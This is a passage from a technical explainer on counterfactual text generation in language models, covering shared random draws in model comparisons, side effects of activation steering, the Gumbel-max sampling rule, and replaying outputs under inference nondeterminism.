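Suppose two models give a good answer to a prompt with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, and any other answer is bad. With separate draws, the stronger model wins $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of comparisons and loses $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. With shared draws and a sampler that satisfies counterfactual stability, it wins 10% and never loses, because every draw that produces a good answer from the weaker model also produces one from the stronger model. The difference between wins and losses is 10 points either way, but shared draws raise the share of ties from 50% to 90%.

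With three models, this can reverse a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two equally common prompts. The table gives each model's chance of a good answer and its win rate averaged over both prompts and both rivals. The last column is wins minus losses.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws | Wins minus losses, either way |
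|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.45% | 5.25% | +0.75 points |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.68% | 2.25% | −0.75 points |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.23% | 3.00% | 0 |

With separate draws, model A beats B with probability $0.40 \times 0.52 = 0.208$ on the first prompt and $1 \times 0.10 = 0.10$ on the second. It beats C with probability $0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20$ on the first and $1 \times 0.11 = 0.11$ on the second. The average is 0.1545, which puts A last. With shared draws, A never wins on the first prompt, and on the second it beats B with probability 0.10 and C with probability 0.11. The average is 0.0525, which puts A first.

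Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that an apparent advantage under separate draws may not be genuine, but in this example the problem seems to be the win rate rather than the separate draws. Even with separate draws, A wins more often than it loses against both B and C. It comes last only because a plain win rate counts ties as losses, and A has more ties. Subtracting losses from wins gives the order A, C, B under both kinds of draws, matching the order of the average scores.

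Shared draws can rank a weaker model first when the pool contains near-copies. Suppose a model beats a rival in 30% of comparisons and loses in 25%, and the pool also contains an exact copy of the model. With shared draws the model always ties with its copy, so its average win rate is 15%, while the rival's is 25%, and the rival ranks first despite being weaker. A developer who compares an original model with several light modifications of it faces much the same problem.

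This may have affected some of the measured rankings. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 questions from a public chat platform, with ten random seeds. In the Llama family, the original 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place with separate draws, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared draws, the original came first alone, at 36.7% against 35.6%, and the two tied with each other 24% more often. But in the Mistral family, an original and two compressed versions ranked equally with separate draws, while shared draws put the original below both, at 27.6% against 28.4% and 28.6%. Compression may have happened to produce answers that GPT-4o rated higher, or the original may have tied with its compressed versions on questions it would otherwise have won.

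The right win rate depends on what one wants to know. The win rate under separate draws measures how often someone who sees one fresh answer from each model would prefer a given model's answer, which is an interventional quantity. The win rate under shared draws is the share of cases in which replacing one model with the other would have improved the answer, which is a counterfactual quantity that depends on the sampler. For choosing between models, average scores are safer where they exist, because they don't depend on how answers are paired. Wins minus losses is a good substitute when answers are either good or bad, but with finer grades it can also depend on the pairing. For example, if two models each give poor, fair and good answers a third of the time, one of them wins two comparisons out of three when its fair answers are paired with the other's poor ones, its good answers with fair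 ones, and its poor answers with good ones.

### Side effects of steering

Two studies from 2026 use interventional methods on a large scale for the last step of the procedure, the search for side effects. Ong and colleagues studied how steering a model towards one behaviour affects others. They computed steering vectors for 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and refusal strictness, in each of three open models. They counted a vector as valid only if it reliably changed its target behaviour.

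Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts from six kinds of conversation, ranging from coding to borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect on empathy, for example, can only show up where empathy is called for. For each vector, they generated four outputs per prompt at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 outputs per model across all vectors. A judge rated every output on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts.

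The group tested thousands of pairs of behaviours, so many would pass a 5% significance test by chance. In the smallest model, about 170 would pass even if steering had no side effects. It therefore applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the effects it reported.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steering vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
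| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The strongest effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one rating point. For example, steering it to explain policies more clearly also made it take more initiative. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the effects.

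The median covers the whole range from the strongest steering against a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it, so a developer who starts from the unsteered model would see only roughly half of it. It is also an average over outputs, so a rise of 0.25 points could mean that every output changed a little or that one in twelve jumped from the lowest rating to the highest. The data do not show which.

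About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. Side effects were also often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A common shortcut predicts side effects from the angle between two steering vectors, but it must fail on these pairs because the angle is the same whichever vector is applied.

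Ong and colleagues tried to do better without running any steered model. From ordinary outputs, they trained a linear detector for each behaviour and a linear map that predicts how a change in one layer's activations affects a later layer's. Passing a steering vector through the map predicts whether it will push the later activations towards or away from a behaviour. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, this method gave the right direction in 68% to 78% of cases, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Using the angle between vectors gave the right direction in 66% to 75% of cases, and the difference could be due to chance, but the new method also covers behaviours that lack a valid steering vector. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering was a better way to predict the size of an effect.

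All these results depend on a language model's ratings. A second judge from another model family ranked outputs very similarly (correlation 0.93), but one author's blind ratings met the group's own standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The ratings clearly respond to something in the text, so they are strong evidence that steering has many side effects, but weaker evidence that the affected behaviours are the ones named.

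Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took steering vectors from a different source, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Adding a feature's direction to the activations steers the model. Duan did this with 300 features in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushed the logits in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread is how many later features moved by more than a threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

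Both measures compare activations or logits on the same text with and without steering, so Duan didn't need to average out sampling noise. However, the results don't directly show how steering would change generated text.

Duan then predicted both measures from properties that require no steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features and how strongly it affects the logits. In all four models, these properties predicted the measurements better than the feature's frequency or typical strength alone. As a practical test, Duan ranked features left out of the fitting, picked 25 to 32 that looked clean and as many that looked messy, and steered with both groups on new texts.

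| | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral spread, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The selected features did better on both measures only in GPT-2-small, and there the result for collateral spread was no longer significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The most useful predictor also differed between models. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which features to try first, but would still need to sample text from the steered model to learn what it writes.

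## Turning the sampler into a fixed rule plus noise

Suppose a language model has only three tokens to choose from, A, B and C, and an edit changes their probabilities like this:

| Token | Original model | Changed model | Changed divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The original model picked A, and we want to know what the changed model would have picked from the same random draws. As with the apology rates, these six probabilities don't determine the answer. The chance that the changed model would still have picked A could be anything from 0 to 60%.

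To narrow this down, we have to specify the sampler as a fixed rule that determines the token from the model's probabilities and the noise. According to Beckers, the competing accounts of counterfactuals for language models differ only in how they represent this sampling step.

### The Gumbel-max rule

The rule that most of this literature uses has three steps.

1. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, draw a number $u_v$ evenly between 0 and 1, and turn it into $G_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$.
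2. Add $G_v$ to the token's logit $\ell_v$.
3. Pick the token with the highest total:

$$T = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + G_v)$$

The numbers $G_v$ follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values such as the largest of many measurements. Its distribution function, the probability that a draw is at most $x$, is

$$F(x) = \exp(-\exp(-x))$$

About 5% of draws are above 3 and about 1% are below −1.5, so the distribution has a longer tail on the right.

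Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change which total is highest. We can therefore use the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, since they differ from the model's own logits only by such a constant. Here is one set of draws for the three tokens:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw between 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gumbel noise | 1.03 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Total in the original model | 0.34 | −0.53 | −1.80 |
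| Total in the changed model | −0.17 | −0.02 | −1.80 |

The original model picks A and the changed model picks B. If A's noise had been 0.2 higher, both would have picked A.

To be a valid sampler, the rule has to pick each token with its softmax probability. Ravfogel and colleagues include the standard proof. Token $i$ has the highest total if its total takes some value $x$ and every other total is below $x$. The total $\ell_i + G_i$ has density $e^{\ell_i - x}\exp(-e^{\ell_i - x})$ at $x$, and another token's total is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\ell_j - x})$. The draws are independent, so we can multiply these terms and integrate over $x$:

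$$P(T = i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell_i - x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}\Big)\,dx$$

where the sum includes token $i$. Write $Z$ for the sum and substitute $s = e^{-x}$:

$$P(T = i) = e^{\ell_i}\int_0^{\infty} e^{-Zs}\,ds = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{Z}$$

which is the softmax probability.

The form of the rule comes from the psychology of choice. Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare options by a fixed value plus random noise, which he assumed was normally distributed. Normal noise would not give softmax probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues use an older theorem from choice theory to show that, with more than two tokens, adding independent noise from one distribution to each logit gives softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel.

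The usual sampling settings count as part of the model rather than part of the noise, because they change only the logits. The program adjusts the logits for temperature before it applies the rule. If top-k or top-p sampling excludes a token, the program gives that token a logit so low that no realistic noise could make its total the highest.

### How often both models pick the same token

Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ in the original model and $q_i$ its probability in the changed model. If both use the rule with the same noise,

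$$P(\text{both pick } i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(\dfrac{p_j}{p_i},\, \dfrac{q_j}{q_i}\right)}$$

provided that neither $p_i$ nor $q_i$ is zero. Moulton and Jiang (2018), in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, proved this formula while designing a method for finding similar items in large collections. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived it again for counterfactuals.

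The formula follows from the result we have just proved. The original model picks $i$ if $G_i > G_j + \ln(p_j/p_i)$ for every other token $j$, and the changed model picks $i$ if $G_i > G_j + \ln(q_j/q_i)$ for every $j$. Both pick $i$ if, for every $j$, $G_i$ exceeds $G_j$ plus the larger of the two logarithms. This is also the condition for $i$ to have the highest total in a single draw where $i$ has logit 0 and every other token $j$ has logit $\ln\max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)$. The formula is the softmax probability of $i$ under those logits.

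For the three tokens it gives

$$P(\text{both A}) = \frac{1}{1 + 1.667 + 0.667} = 0.300$$

$$P(\text{both B}) = \frac{1}{1.667 + 1 + 0.667} = 0.300$$

$$P(\text{both C}) = \frac{1}{2.5 + 2.5 + 1} = 0.167$$

In this example, the known totals determine all the other combinations. The models pick B together 30% of the time, and the original model picks B 30% of the time overall, so an original B always stays B. They pick A together 30% of the time, and the changed model picks A 30% of the time overall, so B and C never turn into A. The original model picks C 20% of the time, and the models pick C together 16.7% of the time, so the remaining 3.3% must turn into B. The changed model also picks C 20% of the time, so the other 3.3% must come from A. That leaves 16.7% for A turning into B.

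| | Changed model picks A | Changed model picks B | Changed model picks C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model picks A | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Original model picks B | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Original model picks C | 0 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the counterfactual probabilities. The last row shows the interventional ones for comparison.

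| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model picked A | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| The original model picked B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The original model picked C | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Fresh draw from the changed model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

So a fresh draw from the changed model is most likely to be B, but if the original model picked A, the changed model would most likely have picked A too. This is because A's noise was probably high when the original model picked it, and high noise also helps A in the changed model. The two kinds of answer are consistent, since averaging the first three rows, weighted by how often the original model picks each token, gives the last row.

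In all three cases, the observed token is more likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh draw (0.6 against 0.3, 1 against 0.5, and 0.833 against 0.2). *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this is generally true under the Gumbel-max rule. The two probabilities are equal only when the token is certain in one of the models or impossible in the changed one.

If the edit does nothing, then $p = q$ and the formula gives $P(\text{both pick } i) = p_i$, so the observed token is certain to stay the same. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) also prove this in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*.

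### How close the rule comes to the best possible agreement

In the example, the two models agree 76.7% of the time under the Gumbel-max rule, compared with 34% with separate draws. The total variation distance $d$ between them is 0.2, so the highest possible agreement is $1 - d = 80\%$.

The whole shortfall is on C. Its probability is 20% in both models, so they could both pick it together 20% of the time, but under the rule they do so only 16.7% of the time. Sometimes C's total is the highest but only slightly above B's, and the edit raises B's total past it. Moulton and Jiang prove that the tokens whose probabilities grew by the largest and smallest factors always reach their maximum. Here those are B and A, and C lies between them.

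With only two tokens, the rule therefore always achieves the best possible agreement. Sinnott and colleagues give the counterfactual probabilities for this case. If an edit raises the probability of "yes" from $p$ to $q$, every "yes" stays, and each "no" becomes "yes" with probability $(q - p)/(1 - p)$. If the probability of "yes" rises from 30% to 40%, for example, each "no" has a one in seven chance of changing.

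For larger vocabularies there is a lower bound. Daliri and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the models agree}) \ge \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

The bound follows from the agreement formula. If $p_i \le q_i$, we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_i$:

$$P(\text{both pick } i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j \max(p_j,\, q_j\,p_i/q_i)} \ge \frac{p_i}{\sum_j \max(p_j, q_j)}$$

If $q_i$ is smaller, the same argument works with $q_i$ in the numerator. Summing over all tokens gives a lower bound of $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) / \sum_j \max(p_j, q_j)$, which equals $(1 - d)/(1 + d)$. In the example, the bound is $0.8/1.2 = 66.7\%$, below the actual 76.7%. Since $1 + d$ is at most 2, the rule achieves at least half of the best possible agreement, as Lorberbom and colleagues also show.

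A similar bound holds for a single observed token. Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2025), in *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples*, prove a result that, for two models, means that an observed token $i$ stays with probability at least

$$\frac{q_i}{p_i + q_i}$$

A token whose probability doesn't fall therefore has at least an even chance of staying, however the other tokens' probabilities change. For C, the bound is 50% and the actual chance is 83.3%.

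Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can reach the best possible agreement, $1 - d$, for every pair of models. The keep-or-replace construction described earlier does reach it, but it uses both models' probabilities to choose the second output. A fixed rule has to choose each output using only one model's probabilities, because the original model produces its text before anyone has decided how to change the model.

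A small example from Daliri and colleagues shows why. Take three models, each of which never picks one of the three tokens and splits its probability evenly between the other two:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second model | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Third model | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any two of these models could agree half the time, but all three can never agree, because each token is impossible for one of them. So at most one of the three pairs agrees on any given draw. The three agreement rates therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time. This equals the lower bound for $d = 1/2$, so no fixed rule can guarantee more agreement.

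A different rule could still do better than Gumbel-max on a particular pair of models, but only by doing worse on another. Daliri and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is unavoidable, but Moulton and Jiang had already proved in 2018 that it is. Their proof shows that removing the shortfall on C would reduce agreement for another pair. It uses a third model with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 for A, B and C. Under the Gumbel-max rule, this model agrees with the original model and with the changed one 88.3% of the time each, the highest rate possible for either pair. Agreement this high requires that the original model picks A whenever the third model does, and that the changed model picks B whenever the third model does. The original and changed models can then both pick C only when the third model picks C, which is one time in six. A rule that made them agree on C more often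 would lower the third model's agreement with at least one of them.

In practice, the rule seems to come much closer to the optimum than the lower bound suggests. Daliri and colleagues compared Google's Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters over 32 tokens of each response, using 20,000 sets of shared draws per token. The models often agreed nearly as much as possible, even though they differ much more than a model usually differs from a lightly edited copy of itself.

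### Counterfactual stability

A rule should choose replacement tokens in a way that makes sense, as well as give high agreement. Oberst and Sontag describe a sampler that fails to do this. In their example, the observed outcome has a probability of 25% both before and after the change, while another outcome falls from 30% to 25%. The sampler can still replace the observed outcome with the other one, and it is hard to see why that one should have happened instead when the change made it less likely.

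Oberst and Sontag's condition of counterfactual stability rules this out. Suppose the original model picked $i$. For any other token $j$, if

$$\frac{q_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

then the changed model would not have picked $j$. In other words, $j$ can replace $i$ only if the change multiplied $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s. The condition compares factors rather than the probabilities themselves, so a token can replace another even if its own probability falls, provided that the other's falls by more.

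The Gumbel-max rule satisfies the condition, and the proof takes only a few lines. If the original model picked $i$, then

$$\ln p_i + G_i > \ln p_j + G_j$$

If the changed model picks $j$ with the same noise, then

$$\ln q_j + G_j > \ln q_i + G_i$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves $\ln p_i + \ln q_j > \ln p_j + \ln q_i$, which is the same as

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

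So whenever $j$ replaces $i$, its probability grew by a larger factor.

In the example, the factors are 0.6 for A, 1 for C and 1.67 for B. A can therefore become C or B, C can become B, and an observed B always stays B, which explains the three zeros in the joint table. C can change even though its own probability is the same in both models, because B's probability rose relative to C's.

With two tokens, the condition reduces to what Pearl calls monotonicity, which means that making an outcome more likely never prevents it when it would have happened anyway. That fixes every counterfactual probability. With three or more tokens, stability doesn't fix all of them. Sinnott and colleagues describe the Gumbel-max coupling as the one characterised by stability, but the example shows that this claim is too strong. Together with the totals, stability implies that A stays 60% of the time and B always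 stays. The other 40% of A's could all become B, all become C, or split in any proportion. Under the Gumbel-max rule, 33.3% become B and 6.7% become C, but other rules that satisfy stability can give different splits.

### From one token to a whole text

To generate a whole text, the program applies the rule once per position with new noise each time. Following Ravfogel and colleagues, let $\theta$ stand for the model, $x$ for the prompt, $w_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$ and $U_t(v)$ for the Gumbel noise of token $v$ at that position. Then

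$$w_t = \arg\max_v\,\big[\ell_\theta(v \mid x, w_{<t}) + U_t(v)\big]$$

Since the model, the prompt and the noise together determine every token, we can write the whole text as a deterministic function of the three:

$$w = F(\theta, x, U)$$

For a changed model $\tilde\theta$, which can include a steering vector or an ablation as well as new weights, the counterfactual text is $\tilde w = F(\tilde\theta, x, U)$, or token by token

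$$\tilde w_t = \arg\max_v\,\big[\ell_{\tilde\theta}(v \mid x, \tilde w_{<t}) + U_t(v)\big]$$

The noise is the same as before, but the changed model conditions on its own earlier tokens $\tilde w_{<t}$ rather than the original ones. Up to and including the first position where the two texts differ, the earlier tokens are identical, so only the change to the model can make the logits differ. After that position, the logits also differ because the earlier tokens differ.

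With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens uses five million noise values, although a program can regenerate them all from one random seed. The noise must also extend past the end of the original text, because the changed model might write a longer one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define noise for infinitely many positions, whereas Chatzi and colleagues define it for a finite number.

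Small differences per token compound over a text. If every position were like the A, B and C example, a text of ten tokens would come out the same only 7% of the time ($0.767^{10}$). A light edit changes most probabilities far less, but even if the models agreed 99% of the time at each position, a text of 25 tokens would stay the same only 78% of the time, and a text of 100 tokens only 37%.

Counterfactual stability holds for each token as long as both models are given the same preceding text, but it doesn't hold for whole texts. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and follows "Yes" with "please" 10% of the time. An edit lowers the probability of "Yes" to 40%, raises that of "please" after "Yes" to 90%, and changes nothing after "No". The probability of "Yes please" rises from 5% to 36%, a factor of 7.2, while that of every answer beginning with "No"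 rises by a factor of only 1.2. If stability applied to whole answers, "Yes please" would never change to another answer under the edit. But the rule is applied to the first token before the second, and it turns a fifth of all "Yes" tokens into "No", so one in five "Yes please" answers would have begun with "No".

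## Replaying an output whose random draws were recorded

If a program recorded the random draws behind a text, finding the counterfactual text only requires running the changed model with the same draws. Chatzi and colleagues worked out a way to reuse the draws that takes little compute when the change is to the text, such as a new name for the hero of a story. The same method also works for changes to the model.

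### Saving the state of the random number generator

A computer's random numbers come from a generator, which computes each number from its current internal state and then updates that state. Restoring an earlier state therefore makes the generator produce the same numbers again.

1. While the model writes the original text, save the generator's state before each token.
2. Copy the original text up to the token to be changed, and put the new token in its place.
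3. At the next position, restore the state saved there and regenerate the Gumbel noise from it.
4. Run the network on the altered text so far, and pick the next token by the Gumbel-max rule with that noise.
5. Append that token and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model ends the text.

Saving states takes far less memory than saving the noise. The five million noise values behind a text of 100 tokens would fill about 20 megabytes at four bytes each. A state in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, consists of 16 integers, so the same text needs 1,600 integers. The memory grows with the length of the text but not with vocabulary size. A replay takes about as long as ordinary generation.

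To cover changes to the model, Corvelo Benz and colleagues add the model $M$ to the equation for the token probabilities:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}, M)$$

Changing a token alters the preceding text $S_{i-1}$, while changing the weights alters $M$. Either change affects the sampler only through the probabilities $D_i$, and the noise $U_i$ stays the same. To replay an output through a changed model, we skip step 2 and regenerate the text from the first token.

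If the replay runs longer than the original output and the program drew no noise past the original's last token, the extra tokens are a fresh sample.

A replay must also use the sampling rule that produced the original output. That rule is often already Gumbel-max. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that most modern programs for running language models use it because it is efficient on graphics processors (GPUs).

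### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a short fantasy story about a captain, with a happy or sad ending. In the original story, Captain Lyra searches for the Golden Isle, which grants a single wish. She finds a chest of gold there, but when she touches the chest, the island fades, and she realises she has sacrificed her crew and family for riches.

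The group then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest in two ways. With fresh draws, the story departed from the original after a few words and became a tale about a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original draws, the second sentence stayed the same, and Maeve also set out for an island that grants a single wish. But she used the wish to bring back her lost love, and the story ended happily.

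Chatzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to small changes. That seems right, but the happy ending doesn't show that the model associates the name Maeve with happiness. A slight shift in the probabilities can change one token, and the model then continues a different story. Other small changes to the first sentence also led to new endings. Renaming the ship brought in a rival captain who defeats Lyra, and replacing "sea" with "blue" reunited her with a lost love. Whether Maeve's stories end happily more often is an interventional question, and answering it would require generating many stories under each name and counting the happy endings.

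For a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 questions from a public collection of chats, using Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered texts. Each replacement was a token the model might plausibly have picked. They then regenerated everything after the replacement, once with fresh random draws and once with the original ones.

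The measure of similarity was edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, adjusted for length. Replays were closer to the original than fresh samples for both models, across the temperatures tested. The same was true with top-k and top-p cut-offs at a temperature of 0.6. Llama's regenerated texts were closer to their originals than Ministral's under both methods, so a small distance partly reflects how predictable a model is.

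### Replaying without a change

Before trusting a replay, one should run it on the original model with nothing changed and check that it returns the original text, token for token. If it doesn't, some of the differences that appear after a change will come from the replay procedure.

A common cause of failure is reusing a random seed in the wrong place. Suppose a model wrote "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." Someone supplies the first sentence as input and restarts the program with the same seed to regenerate the second. The random number generator starts over, so the first token of the second sentence gets the noise that originally produced "My". The no-change check catches this error because the second sentence usually comes out different even though the first is unchanged. Saving the generator's state at each token avoids the problem.

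If only the weights change, a single seed is enough in principle, since both models start from the same prompt. But a server often processes several users' requests together, and then the draws for one request can depend on the others. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The program gives each request its own seed and uses a fixed formula to compute the Gumbel noise from that seed.

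Speculative decoding also complicates replay. To save time, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, so the noise no longer enters in the usual way. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a server using a standard version of this method would have to record whether each token was accepted, redrawn after a rejection, or added at the end of an accepted series.

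### When server load changes the text

Even with the right noise, a replay can fail because the logits come out slightly different. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains how this affects language models. A server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is. GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. The numbers computed for an answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

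The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

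At higher temperatures, a tiny error in the logits matters only if the two highest totals are nearly equal. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the chance that they lie within a small distance $\delta$ of each other is approximately

$$P(\text{gap} < \delta) \approx \delta\,\Big(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\Big)$$

where the bracket is the probability that two independent draws give different tokens. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, this probability was about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. A gap below 0.01 should therefore occur about once in 400 tokens. That is rare for a single token, but one flipped token can change the whole text after it.

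Several groups have tried to remove these differences. LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B under varying batch conditions and found up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials. SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same output every time, but was about 34% slower on average. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users who set a seed without turning on this mode get the same noise, but the logits can still vary with server load.

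The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer cut the speed of an eleven-request batch by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) proposes an approach with less overhead, based on scheduling and padding the batches. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixing the kernels isn't enough if the scheduler or the cache, which stores earlier computations for reuse, gives them different inputs.

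Researchers who plan a replay in advance can accept a slower system. Replaying a harmful answer from last month is harder, because the server probably produced it in its ordinary mode and nobody recorded the batch sizes.

The hardware and the number format should also stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that they diverged much less with 32-bit numbers than with a common 16-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that switching formats alone can change greedy outputs. If the original model ran in one format and the edited model runs in another, a replay mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the format.

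### Measuring how well a replay works

When an exact match isn't possible, one can check the text token by token. Karvonen and colleagues developed such a check to let customers verify that a company is running the model it promised. It feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, regenerates the noise from the seed, and tests at each position whether the token in the text has the highest total. Because each position uses the text's own earlier tokens, one mismatch doesn't cause others.

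The table shows how often the tokens matched when different setups generated the text and the original model on an H200 GPU checked it.

| Setup that generated the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same type of GPU | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Same model, A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Same model, different software (Hugging Face) | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 97% |
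| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Same model, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

For the largest model, moving to another GPU changed about as many tokens as compressing the weights to 8 bits, and changing the software altered even more. A researcher who replayed a compressed model on a different GPU could easily mistake the effect of the hardware for that of the compression. A high match rate can also mislead. In the last row, at least three-quarters of the tokens matched even with the wrong noise, because many tokens are almost certain to be chosen whatever the noise.

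Small mismatches suggest rounding, while frequent large ones suggest that the noise is wrong. When the same Llama model ran on the same type of GPU, one token in 1,000 fell short of the highest total by more than 0.12, leaving aside tokens excluded by the cut-offs. With the wrong seed, one in ten fell short by more than 2.16.

### Cut-offs and vocabularies

A replay can pass the no-change check and still go wrong once the model changes. One reason is that top-k and top-p sampling can exclude different tokens before and after the change. Chatzi and colleagues warn that counterfactual stability is then no longer guaranteed. Here is an example in which the program keeps only the two most probable tokens:

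| Token | Original model | Changed model | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.44 | Both |
| B | 0.31 | 0.27 | Original only |
| C | 0.29 | 0.29 | Changed only |

Suppose the original model picked A. The change raised A's probability and left C's alone, so under counterfactual stability C should not replace A. But C's noise may have been high enough to beat A in the original model too, where only the cut-off excluded C. C replaces A in 27% of these cases, according to the formula for how often both models pick the same token, applied to the probabilities after the cut-off.

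Stability still holds for the probabilities after the cut-off, because C's probability rises from zero, and fails only for the probabilities the network computes before the cut-off. To detect such cases, one can save the list of permitted tokens at each position and look for replacement tokens that were not on the original list.

The data from Karvonen and colleagues, who kept at most 50 tokens and a total probability of 95%, indicate how often cut-offs matter. When Llama with 4-bit weights generated the text, the original model's cut-offs excluded 0.9% of the generated tokens, which accounted for roughly one in eight mismatches. When the original model generated the text on the same type of GPU, the cut-offs excluded only 0.04%.

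Replay also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token. If the vocabularies differ in size, the program may stop with an error. If only the order differs, the program runs without an error but gives tokens the wrong noise, so the result resembles a fresh sample. Developers sometimes add tokens when they fine-tune a model. If all the noise comes from a single running generator, even one added token requires an extra draw at each position, which can shift all the later noise.

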